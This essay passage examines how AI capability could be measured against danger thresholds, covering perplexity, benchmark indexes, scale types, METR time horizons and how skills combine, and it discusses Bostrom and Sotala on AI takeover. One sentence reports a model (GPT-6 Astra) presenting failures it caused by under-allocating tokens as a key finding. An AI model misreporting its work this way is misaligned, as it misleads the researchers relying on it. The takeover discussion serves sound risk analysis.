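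Pachocki could reply that perplexity measures potential. He holds that a base model contains latent abilities, so GPT-4's base model may already have had many of the abilities that OpenAI later drew out of similar models. A limit on potential would be cautious, and perhaps good. But to set it, a developer would have to know how much ability future techniques could draw out of a given base model, and in 2023 nobody knew this about GPT-4. The finished system's capability would depend on the quality of the base model and on what people had done with it since. OpenAI partly concedes this in its endorsement by proposing perplexity alongside other evaluations.

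Mowshowitz also doubts how much of the leap in mathematics Pachocki can attribute to lower perplexity. The leap came when OpenAI switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, but almost everything about its models was improving at the same time. Pachocki himself stresses that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which values. He extrapolated his window of 0.68 to 0.70 from a few earlier leaps, and it does not identify any particular harm. Even if log-perplexity were a perfect C, no one could yet read a T for a cyberattack or a pandemic from the graph.

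Comparing models from different companies is harder than Microsoft's example suggests, because log-perplexity is an average per token and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 100-byte passage equally well, each with a total surprise (the sum of −ln p over the passage) of 20. If one company splits the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their models' log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. That difference comes entirely from how the text is split, yet it is about as large as the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to the models with transformative abilities in mathematics. Some observers suspect that a change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o has affected even OpenAI's own graph.

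Suleyman suggests fixing this problem by reporting bits per byte, which divides the total surprise by the passage's length in bytes and gives both models in the example the same score. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, developed another way to correct for differences in tokens.

The choice of text is harder to correct for. OpenAI's figures come from its internal codebase, and Pachocki notes that a test on code would put GPT-2 and GPT-3 at a disadvantage, given what OpenAI had trained them on. A model can improve on one kind of text without improving equally on others. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected to the usual practice of reporting one perplexity for a mixed collection, and built *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures how well models fit 546 separate domains. If companies agreed on a limit measured on code, one of them could shift more of its training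 to biology and stay within the limit while its models became more useful for biological weapons. A different test text would shift the problem, since any average over texts gives each subject some weight.

Perplexity can also rank models in the wrong order on a single kind of text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower, or better, perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident each model is. In a contrived case, one model always gives the correct token a probability of 45 percent and a wrong token 55 percent. Its best guess is never right, and its log-perplexity is 0.80. A second model gives the correct token a probability of 90 percent nine times out of ten, but only 0.01 percent the tenth time. Its best guess is right 90 percent of the time, yet its log-perplexity is worse, at 1.02.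 Real models of similar design rarely differ this much in confidence, so the proof matters most for comparisons between models trained in different ways.

Training compute, the older single measure, doesn't reflect gains from better data and design, while perplexity does. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers perplexity as a basis for pacing AI because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute. Perplexity also predicted behaviour better than size or training compute did among older and smaller models. Neither perplexity nor a limit on pretraining compute accounts for what a developer or user adds later.

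### Equal scores and unequal abilities

An index built from the test results of finished systems avoids that blind spot, at least for the tools and settings that the testers use. But the index has to combine those results, and how it combines them can affect which model ranks first.

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, changed the tests behind its index twice within a week. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports how this affected two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable first led by 66 to 61. Its lead shrank to 57 to 55 when the company added new tests and dropped a science test that models had largely mastered. The models then tied at 53 when the company added two more tests, which covered command-line work and the automation of business tasks.

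Each version of the index was a defensible summary. The models had different strengths, and when one model leads on some tests and another leads on others, either can rank first depending on how the tests are weighted. Only a model that scores at least as well as the others on every test stays ahead under any weighting.

Epoch's index gave similar results for the same two models. Astra led overall by 166 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164, while Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics. Even "software engineering" may be too broad a category, since Astra did better than Fable on Artificial Analysis's command-line tests. The overall scores also change as results accumulate. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 by late October.

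A difference of two or three points might seem too small to matter on a scale where GPT-5 scores 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is a separate question whether equal steps on such a scale, or on METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, represent equal gains. Epoch AI has also tested whether models with similar index scores do equally well at work outside the benchmarks.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how six models did on 11 tasks from Epoch researchers' own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research. The researchers graded the results against the standards they apply to colleagues. Fable 5.1 and Astra each met 65 percent of the criteria on average. The two models also had similar scores on the index, so in this case the index matched their performance at work. The graders still counted 65 percent as a failure. In one pilot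 experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

The index matched the test results less closely in the next round, in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the successors of both models, which were roughly tied at the top of the index. Astra again averaged 65 percent, but Fable scored 17 points higher. The sample is small, people graded the work by hand, and the tasks reflect one organisation's habits, so the size of the gap may differ in other workplaces.

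Other evidence from the same month suggests that the difference between the two was real. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including cybersecurity and biology, but found it bad at software engineering. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz) collected reports from users who praised its work on hard mathematical problems and others who said it often misunderstood what they wanted. Nobody switched to the model at Every, a company of about 30 people that tried it on its daily work.

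Whether a 17-point gap matters for a threshold depends on where the pass mark is. Epoch allows a model to take over a task only if it meets every criterion. Neither model did so on any task, so the tie on the index was accurate for that purpose. But if some other job needed only 75 percent of the criteria, only Fable could do it, and a developer could not tell this from the two models' index scores.

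## Does the distance below a threshold mean anything?

A developer that reports a safety margin claims both that its model is below the threshold and that the gap is big enough to rely on. The second claim requires a scale on which the size of a gap means something. Epoch AI set the scale of its index by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so the 15 percent difference does not mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable. If Epoch AI added 1,000 to every value, the index would describe the benchmark results just as well, but GPT-5's score would be less than 2 percent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

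### Four kinds of scale

In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years, without agreeing, whether sensations such as loudness can be measured. S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale was their main example, thought they were really disagreeing about the meaning of "measurement". His 1946 paper, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales into four kinds according to how freely one can change the numbers without losing information.

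| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Example | What a developer could say on such a scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Swap any labels | Numbers on football shirts | "These two models are of different types" |
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | "The model is below the threshold" |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Celsius temperature, calendar dates | "The model is halfway from last year's model to the threshold" |
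| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, weight, periods of time | "The model is at a quarter of the threshold" |

Each scale also supports the claims in the rows above it. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement*, restates the principle behind the table, which is to use only statistics that stay the same when someone switches between equally legitimate sets of numbers.

Many capability tests produce only a ranking. Suppose a red team orders five hacking tasks from easiest to hardest, much as Clymer and colleagues proposed, and the model can do the first three. The team then has to number the tasks.

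| Task | Numbering A | Numbering B | Numbering C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a known software flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Write code that exploits it | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Break into a practice network (the model's best) | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Break into a defended company network | 4 | 10 | 29 |
| Carry out the attack the developer fears | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| **Gap between the model and the attack** | **2** | **27** | **3** |

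The model's level is below the attack's in every column. In column B it looks safely distant, at a tenth of the attack's level, but in column C it is at nine tenths. If the red team knows only the order of difficulty, it has no reason to prefer one column to another. Structural engineers had a similar problem, known as the invariance problem, but unlike the red team, they knew where failure began.

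Stevens accepted that psychologists constantly average ordinal scores, that the results are often fruitful, and that banning the practice would probably do no good. The averages are wrong only to the extent that the steps are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson go further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objecting to using his categories to decide which statistics people may calculate. So a developer could reasonably reply that the steps on its scale are roughly equal, and that this is good enough. But nobody can check whether a gap of 27 is safer than a gap of 3 in the way that a psychologist can check whether averaged test scores predict exam results.

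### Halfway to an expert

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises developers to design thresholds with adequate margins of safety, because risk estimates and the effects of safeguards are both uncertain. One simple way to do this is to set the limit halfway between a novice and a human expert.

Suppose that on a virology test of 100 questions, novices get 20 right and experts get 90. If the limit is halfway between them, at 55, a model that gets 50 is within it. The testers then add 40 questions that novices get wrong and that both the model and the experts get right. Novices still have 20, experts now have 130, and the halfway mark is 75. The model now has 90, well over the limit, although the model, the novices and the experts know no more virology than before. Stevens warned specifically against this kind of midpoint because it assumes that the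 scale's intervals are equal, which is "precisely the property which is open to question".

A statistical model of the scores does not solve the problem. Suppose the limit is halfway between 130 on Epoch's index and a danger level of 170, which makes it 150. Now give each model and each benchmark a new number,

$$k = 2^{(C-130)/10}$$

where C is its old value on the index (for a benchmark, its difficulty). The values 130, 150 and 170 become 1, 4 and 16. Halfway between 1 and 16 is 8.5, which corresponds to 161 on the old index. A model at 155 is therefore past halfway on one scale and short of it on the other. Yet Epoch's formula, rewritten in terms of k, predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could favour either scale.

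On any given benchmark, equal steps on Epoch's index multiply the odds of success by the same factor. This helps predict test results, but it doesn't show whether going from 150 to 160 adds as much dangerous ability as going from 160 to 170.

A halfway limit on a fixed test can still be a good rule, because everyone can check whether a model has crossed it. But reaching that limit doesn't mean that half the danger, or half the work, remains.

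The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, also asks developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that bring out less than the model can do, and safeguards that fail or that people get around. These allowances are sensible, but the code sets no unit for the total. Capability gains might be measured in months, test errors in percentage points and safeguard failures in probabilities. To add them up, a developer would first have to convert them to a common measure. The obvious candidate is risk, which is the hardest to estimate.

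### Buffers of compute and time

Computation and time both have a true zero, so "four times as much" means the same thing in any unit. Anthropic used both in two policies from 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*. Under these policies, a model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. It met that description in either of two cases:

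- It performed better on automated tests in risky domains, by "4x or more in Effective Compute".
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Effective compute expresses a performance improvement as the extra training computation that would have produced it. If a better algorithm improves a model as much as quadrupling the computation would have, that counts as a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic said it measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of better elicitation.

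Both figures count from the last full assessment, and neither measures how far the model is from a threshold. They protect anyone only if that assessment found a gap larger than the model could cross before the next one. To show this, Anthropic required the assessors to argue that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques, and to forecast informally how its results would improve before the next round. A footnote added that if a model was only just below a threshold, the official in charge could allow less than a fourfold increase. The assessors therefore had to judge the size of the gap themselves, and the fourfold rule determined when they had to do so again.

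A fixed period also contains more progress when progress speeds up. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports METR's finding that since October 2025 scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. At that rate six months brings what used to take about eleven, or anywhere from nine to seventeen given METR's range of uncertainty. (The comparison itself assumes that equal steps on the index are equal amounts of progress.)

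### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure capability itself in a real unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the time skilled people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

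In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes the method. Its suite has about 230 tasks, which take people between one second and more than 20 hours. METR times people on the tasks where it can and otherwise relies on a researcher's estimate. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same curve as Epoch's, except that it uses logarithms of time. Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person.

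With horizons in hours, a developer can convert a gap into months. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If a dangerous project takes a person T hours, the time until models reach it is

$$\text{months} = 3.6 \times \log_2 (T/h)$$

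A fourfold gap is two doublings, or about seven months. At that rate, models would go from 27 hours to 108, nearly three working weeks, by the middle of 2027.

### The gap depends on the success rate

The method doesn't require a 50 percent success rate, and other rates give very different gaps. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that Opus 4.5, then the record holder, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. A 20-hour task was therefore about four times as long as the model's horizon at 50 percent and 44 times as long as its horizon at 80 percent. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the first gap closes in about seven months and the second in about 20.

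The success rate that matters depends on the harm. A saboteur with only one chance needs high reliability, but a criminal who can keep trying may accept one success in ten. An argument that a model can't cause a harm requires its chance of success to be close to zero, which is a much stronger condition than the task being longer than the model's 50 percent horizon. The two published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply that β was about 0.58. With that value, METR's curve gives the model a 30 percent chance of completing the 20-hour task, even though the task is about four times as long as its 50 percent horizon.

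That figure is probably too high. METR thinks its curves tend to be too shallow, partly because models' occasional failures on very easy tasks distort the fit. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raise the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. Applying both corrections in full still leaves the model with about an 11 percent chance of success, so a fourfold margin is less reassuring here than it would be for a beam.

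### The trend and the starting point

The seven-month estimate for a fourfold gap also assumes that the trend holds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, which would make the gap last 14 months. Even within a single period, the measured doubling time depends on the tasks used. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55 percent, and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent, although the models had not changed.

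The position of any one model is even less certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the danger level were 48 hours, four times the estimate, the model might have been nearly a year away from it or already past it. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit. This problem will recur whenever models catch up with the tests, which is also when the distance to the danger level matters most.

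ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested what happens if the estimates of how long tasks take people are wrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but an error as large as the typical spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That shift equals more than four months of progress at the current pace, so a seven-month margin might be three months or eleven. The error would partly cancel if the estimate for the dangerous task were wrong in the same way.

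Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents succeeded 46 percent of the time on OpenAI researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of roughly three hours, compared with 27 hours for the best public models on METR's new tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, the two figures are 11 months apart. Within OpenAI's research, success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models. A developer worried about biological weapons would need a horizon measured on laboratory planning, not on software.

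### Equal steps and unequal danger

Hours are a ratio scale, so a 12-hour task is 12 times as long as a one-hour task. But a model with a 12-hour horizon isn't necessarily 12 times as capable as a model with a one-hour horizon. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, released about three months apart, the horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. That is a bigger gain in hours than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it is also just a little more than one doubling. Both descriptions are accurate about task length, but neither shows how much more damage the newer model could do.

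Doublings may not be equal to one another either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relationship was close to a straight line, which supports using doublings for today's models. But the older suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and a project that ends in a catastrophe could take much longer.

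Perplexity has the same weakness, as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI recognised when he proposed it as a shared limit. Some of any text is unpredictable even in principle, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. He expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, while smaller improvements in perplexity bring larger leaps in intelligence. If the floor is 0.60, a fall in log-perplexity from 0.90 to 0.85 removes a sixth of the removable error, and a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half. If the floor is 0.50, the same two steps remove an eighth and a quarter. A buffer of 0.05 below an agreed limit would therefore protect less as models improved, and developers couldn't calculate how much less without knowing the floor.

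### What months can measure

Margins measured in months or computation keep their meaning however anyone relabels the capability scale. They measure how soon a model might reach the threshold, or how much computation that would take. This helps a developer plan. If better safeguards take nine months to build and models are likely to reach the threshold in seven, the developer can subtract one from the other, because both are in months, and see that the safeguards would probably be two months late.

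The developer still has to decide where the threshold is. Putting a catastrophe on METR's scale requires knowing how many hours a skilled person would need to cause one, which can only be estimated from parts of the task that people can safely attempt. The number of months left before a model reaches the threshold also doesn't indicate how dangerous the model will be when it does. Seven months might separate a model that adds almost no risk from one that adds slightly more, or from one that could help kill millions of people.

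## Can strength in one skill make up for weakness in another?

Most serious harms take more than one skill, so a developer trying to find the capability level at which an AI becomes dangerous has to know how skills combine. Suppose an attacker targeting an electricity company must first trick an employee into opening a file, which takes persuasion, and then move through the company's network, which takes hacking skill. An AI that persuades brilliantly but hacks badly might be harmless because it would get stuck at the second step, or dangerous because it could talk an engineer into handing over the passwords.

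A graph can show each AI system as a point, with hacking skill along the bottom and persuasion up the side. With only two skills, the threshold surface is a line that separates the systems that could carry out the attack from those that could not. The line's shape depends on how the two skills work together.

If the skills add together, the line is straight and slopes down. Greater skill at persuasion lowers the hacking skill an attacker needs, so a system can be on the dangerous side even if it is poor at one of the two.

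If the attack requires a minimum level of both skills, the line is L-shaped, with its corner at the two minimums. Only systems above and to the right of the corner are dangerous. A system with too little of the skill on the horizontal axis can't make up for it by being more persuasive.

If either skill alone is enough, the line runs left and down from the corner, like an L rotated by half a turn. Only systems both below and to the left of the corner are safe.

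### Two formulas from exam design

People who design exams have the same problem, because many exam questions take several skills. They use item response theory, whose one-skill version is the S-shaped curve behind Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons. Tamano and Mochihashi (2026), in *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation*, set out the two main ways of extending it to several skills. In the compensatory model, the chance that a student with skills x and y gets a question right is

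$$p = \sigma(a_1 x + a_2 y - b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> set how much each skill counts, and b is the difficulty. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50 percent, 3 becomes 95 percent and −1 becomes 27 percent. Because the formula adds the skills together, a student can make up for less of one with more of the other.

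In the non-compensatory model, each skill has its own difficulty, and the chances multiply:

$$p = \sigma(a_1(x - b_1)) \times \sigma(a_2(y - b_2))$$

If one factor is close to zero, the product is too, however large the other is. In Tamano and Mochihashi's example, a student who understands equations but can't handle fractions will not solve an equation containing fractions.

They count questions that either skill could answer as compensatory. For judging danger, it helps to give such cases a formula of their own, the chance that at least one of two independent methods works:

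$$p = 1 - [1 - \sigma(x)]\,[1 - \sigma(y)]$$

When the difficulties are 0 and the weights are 1, a system with skills of 3 and −4 has a 27 percent chance of success if the skills are added together, because the low second skill counts against it. If either skill is enough, its chance is 95 percent, because it can use the first alone.

### Which of two systems is more dangerous?

Two systems, A and B, can have skills with the same sum even if A's are lopsided (3 and −1) and B's are equal (1 and 1).

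| How the skills combine | Formula | A (3, −1) | B (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | σ(x + y) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The attack takes both | σ(x)σ(y) | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Either is enough | 1 − [1 − σ(x)][1 − σ(y)] | 0.97 | 0.93 |

B is twice as likely as A to succeed when the attack requires both skills, but A is slightly more likely to succeed when either skill is enough. Which of them is more dangerous therefore depends on the attack.

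The last two rows assume that success at one step is independent of success at the other, but B would lead in the middle row even without that assumption. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a disaster that requires several conditions can't be more probable than any one of them, so A's chance is at most 27 percent, the chance of its weaker step. B's is at least 46 percent, because its two steps each fail 27 percent of the time, or at most 54 percent combined. A's lead in the bottom row, however, would disappear if B's two methods rarely failed together.

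An index has to put A above B, below B or level with it, and each of these is wrong for at least one of the attacks. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the choice explicit with a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \cdots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

The scores in each area are s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub>, and the exponent p controls how far strengths offset weaknesses. Suppose one system scores 0.9 and 0.1 in two areas, and another scores 0.4 in both. The second system's combined score is 0.4 for any p. With p = 1, which gives the ordinary average, the first system scores higher, at 0.5. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and the first system's score drops to 0.3, below the second's. It is only 0.18 with p = −1, and as p falls further it approaches 0.1, the system's weakest score.

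The paper suggests combining the results for a range of exponents if someone needs a single number. That may be reasonable for tracking general progress. But a particular attack combines skills in its own way, and including the results for other ways will not make the estimate for that attack more accurate.

### Uneven systems

A single threshold would still work if every AI system had the same balance of skills. Similarly, a column has one failure load when the compression and bending on it increase in a fixed proportion.

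*A Definition of AGI* (2025) assessed actual AI systems in ten areas of cognition and found their abilities highly uneven. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also proposes profiling each system, by comparing it with a sample of people on ten faculties.

Using one skill in place of another already hides some of this unevenness. For example, a large context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) can partly make up for a lack of lasting memory of past work. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and warns that they can create a brittle appearance of general ability. But they may still be good enough for a particular task, and someone who wants to cause harm doesn't need a model with general ability.

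Compensating for a weakness takes skill too. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) illustrates this skill with a student who puts off work, gets a D on a midterm and then works twice as hard. By contrast, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stuck with a bad strategy in a chess endgame. Later models may well avoid that failure. But a system can't work around a weakness unless it notices that its plan is failing and tries another, so two systems with otherwise the same strengths and weaknesses could differ in how much harm they can do.

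It is hard to tell from test results which of the two exam formulas is right. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) reviews studies in which researchers generated answers with the multiplying formula and then fitted the adding formula to them. On average, the adding formula estimated students' skills almost as well as the multiplying one, especially when the two skills were highly correlated. But for students who were strong in one skill and weak in the other, it greatly underestimated the stronger skill.

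Tamano and colleagues worked out why. The two formulas disagree mainly about lopsided students. The adding formula predicts that such a student's strength will be enough to get many questions right, so when the student gets them wrong, the fitting procedure lowers its estimate of that strength. The team also found that the procedure slightly overestimates the skills of students near the average.

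AI benchmark scores are correlated too, so a developer could make the same mistake. Suppose a model is excellent at virology but poor at planning, and the test questions require both. The developer would underestimate its skill at virology, and might be surprised by how dangerous the model became once someone improved its planning.

### Bostrom's argument that one ability can produce others

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI's levels of the two skills are fixed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a sufficiently capable AI could use the abilities it has to acquire the ones it lacks.

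He describes three forms of superintelligence: a mind that works much faster than a person, a large collection of minds working together, and a mind whose thinking is better in quality. They are good at different tasks, so they differ in what he calls direct reach. *Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his conclusion that their indirect reach is the same, because each could eventually build the others.

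Bostrom then lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving AI, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI that was good enough at improving AI could give itself social skills. One that was good at strategy could get human programmers to concentrate on improving it. But *Superintelligence 8*, from the same guide, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

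This matters for system A, with its skills of 3 and −1. If an attack requires both skills, A has a 26 percent chance of success, compared with 53 percent for B. A would match B once its weak skill reached about 0.25. If A could use its strong skill to improve the weak one by 0.25 a month, it would catch up in five months. A test on the day of release would measure A's current skills, but not how far A could improve them by itself.

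Bostrom also describes a threshold of his own, which *Superintelligence 8* calls the "wise singleton sustainability threshold". A set of abilities exceeds it if a patient and careful agent, with no internal conflicts and no opponents, could use those abilities to take over much of the accessible universe. He thinks the threshold is low enough that human intelligence exceeds it, as would some sets of abilities that were strong in only a few narrow areas. The threshold applies to combinations of abilities rather than to a single quantity, and it holds only under the conditions Bostrom specifies. An agent with no opponents has all the time it needs to develop the abilities it lacks. He says that for an AI that people can notice and switch off, what matters is how its abilities compare with theirs.

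The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could improve its AI much faster than everyone else. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes his view that "intelligence" is a name for having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". OpenAI's agents have succeeded unevenly across the company's own research tasks, which gives his view some support because it suggests that even AI research is not one skill. But an AI only has to improve the modules that a given harm requires.

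*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three ways: as the ability to do most human mental tasks, as a one-dimensional quantity, and as general skill at prediction and planning. His argument is most plausible with the third meaning, because an agent that plans well can plan to learn. A high score on a long list of tasks would not show that an agent can do this.

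The computer scientist Ernest Davis accepts that intelligence might grow a great deal but questions how much power that would bring. Bostrom's argument begins with the small increase in brain size that separated humans from other apes and made them dominant. Davis points out that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. An AI might be far more intelligent than people without controlling them, just as an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't control what mice do.

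### When one ability is enough

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), the AI researcher Kaj Sotala makes a different argument, which doesn't require the AI to learn anything. Sotala asks readers to imagine an AI that has only the abilities it needs to take over the world. It would not be a superintelligence, since people would still be better than it at many things, but it would be just as dangerous.

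Sotala calls such abilities crucial capabilities, and focuses on three that could do great damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He counts ten million deaths as a catastrophe, and an AI might be able to cause that many with much less ability than it would need to take over the world. In the full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he suggests that crucial capabilities could appear anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence.

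Sotala uses this idea to answer people who dismiss the danger because intelligence has many dimensions. He agrees that it does, but argues that an AI only has to be strong in the ones that matter. By the same reasoning, the lack of a single number T would not be evidence that AI is safe.

He adds that many different combinations of abilities could be equally dangerous, including some that nobody has thought of. If so, strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, even when each pathway to a harm has strict minimum requirements. Suppose one pathway requires a hacking skill of 3 and a persuasion skill of 1, and another requires a hacking skill of 1 and a persuasion skill of 4. A system with a hacking skill of 2 can't use the first pathway, but it can use the second if its persuasion skill is at least 4.

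On the graph, the dangerous region is now everything above and to the right of either corner, and its edge looks like a staircase. A system with a hacking skill of 2.9 and a persuasion skill of 3.9 falls just short of both pathways and is safe. A system with a hacking skill of 3 and a persuasion skill of 1 is dangerous, although it is barely better at hacking and far weaker at persuasion. As people discover more pathways, the staircase gains more steps, and it may come to look like the sloping line in the case where skills add up.

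The staircase is a problem for Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, in which the developer tests the easiest pathway first. The first pathway is easier for a system that is good at hacking and the second for one that is good at persuasion, so the developer has to test both.

### The bottleneck view

The opposing view is that the weakest skill decides. Its standard model comes from economics. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, describes production as a set of tasks in which a mistake in any one can spoil the result. He named it after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the expected value V of the product follows

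$$V \propto q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

where q<sub>i</sub> is how well someone does task i, as a share of a perfect performance. This has the same structure as the non-compensatory exam formula. *O-Ring Theory* gives one of the model's main assumptions as the impossibility of replacing one highly skilled worker with several less skilled ones.

A harmful project might have ten tasks, with each q being an AI's chance of succeeding at one of them. If the AI succeeds at nine of the tasks 95 percent of the time and at the tenth 1 percent of the time, its chance of completing the project is 0.6 percent. Perfecting the nine strong skills would raise that only to 1 percent, so the weak skill does provide protection. But improving the tenth skill from 1 percent to 50 percent would raise the chance of completing the project to 32 percent, fifty times as high, even though the AI's average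 score over the ten tasks would rise by only five percentage points.

For some harms, the main obstacle may be getting physical materials. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman and colleagues observe that giving a novice knowledge about weapons might be a tolerable risk if the novice had almost no chance of getting the materials. They still set their threshold conservatively because nobody can estimate that chance reliably. Lack of hands-on skill may be another obstacle, since someone can understand every step of a laboratory procedure and still be unable to carry it out. Researchers have therefore run trials with novices in real laboratories.

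Bostrom thinks needing physical help would not delay a superintelligence for long. He repeats a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI designs molecular machinery, orders the parts by email and finds someone to mix them. Only the design requires superhuman ability. Every skill is necessary, so the scenario fits the multiplying formula, but the requirements for the other skills are low. Bostrom concludes that one human helper would probably be enough. On the bottleneck view, however, a willing helper is not enough if the mixing takes years of practice.

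### Which view fits a given harm

Neither view has to be right about every harm. Collins's *O-ring and foolproof sectors* describes the economist Garett Jones's model of an economy with two parts. In the O-ring part, no number of less skilled workers can replace a skilled worker. The other part, which Jones calls foolproof, includes cleaning and gardening. A less skilled cleaner takes longer but doesn't ruin the building, so two can replace one skilled cleaner.

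Some crimes are foolproof in this sense. A badly written fraudulent email catches fewer victims than a good one, but the sender can make up the difference by sending more. Breaking into a closely guarded network is more like launching a shuttle if a single mistake alerts the defenders and ends the attempt. The most useful thing to know about a step is therefore what happens when it fails. Persistence can replace skill when the attacker can see the failure and easily try again, but not when the failure ends the attack.

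The answer also depends on whether the attacker can get past a step in another way, as when persuasion yields a password that hacking could not. The attacker's deadline matters too, because Bostrom's argument requires time for learning. A model might be able to retrain itself if it runs unsupervised for months, but it can't if it must complete the attack within one conversation.

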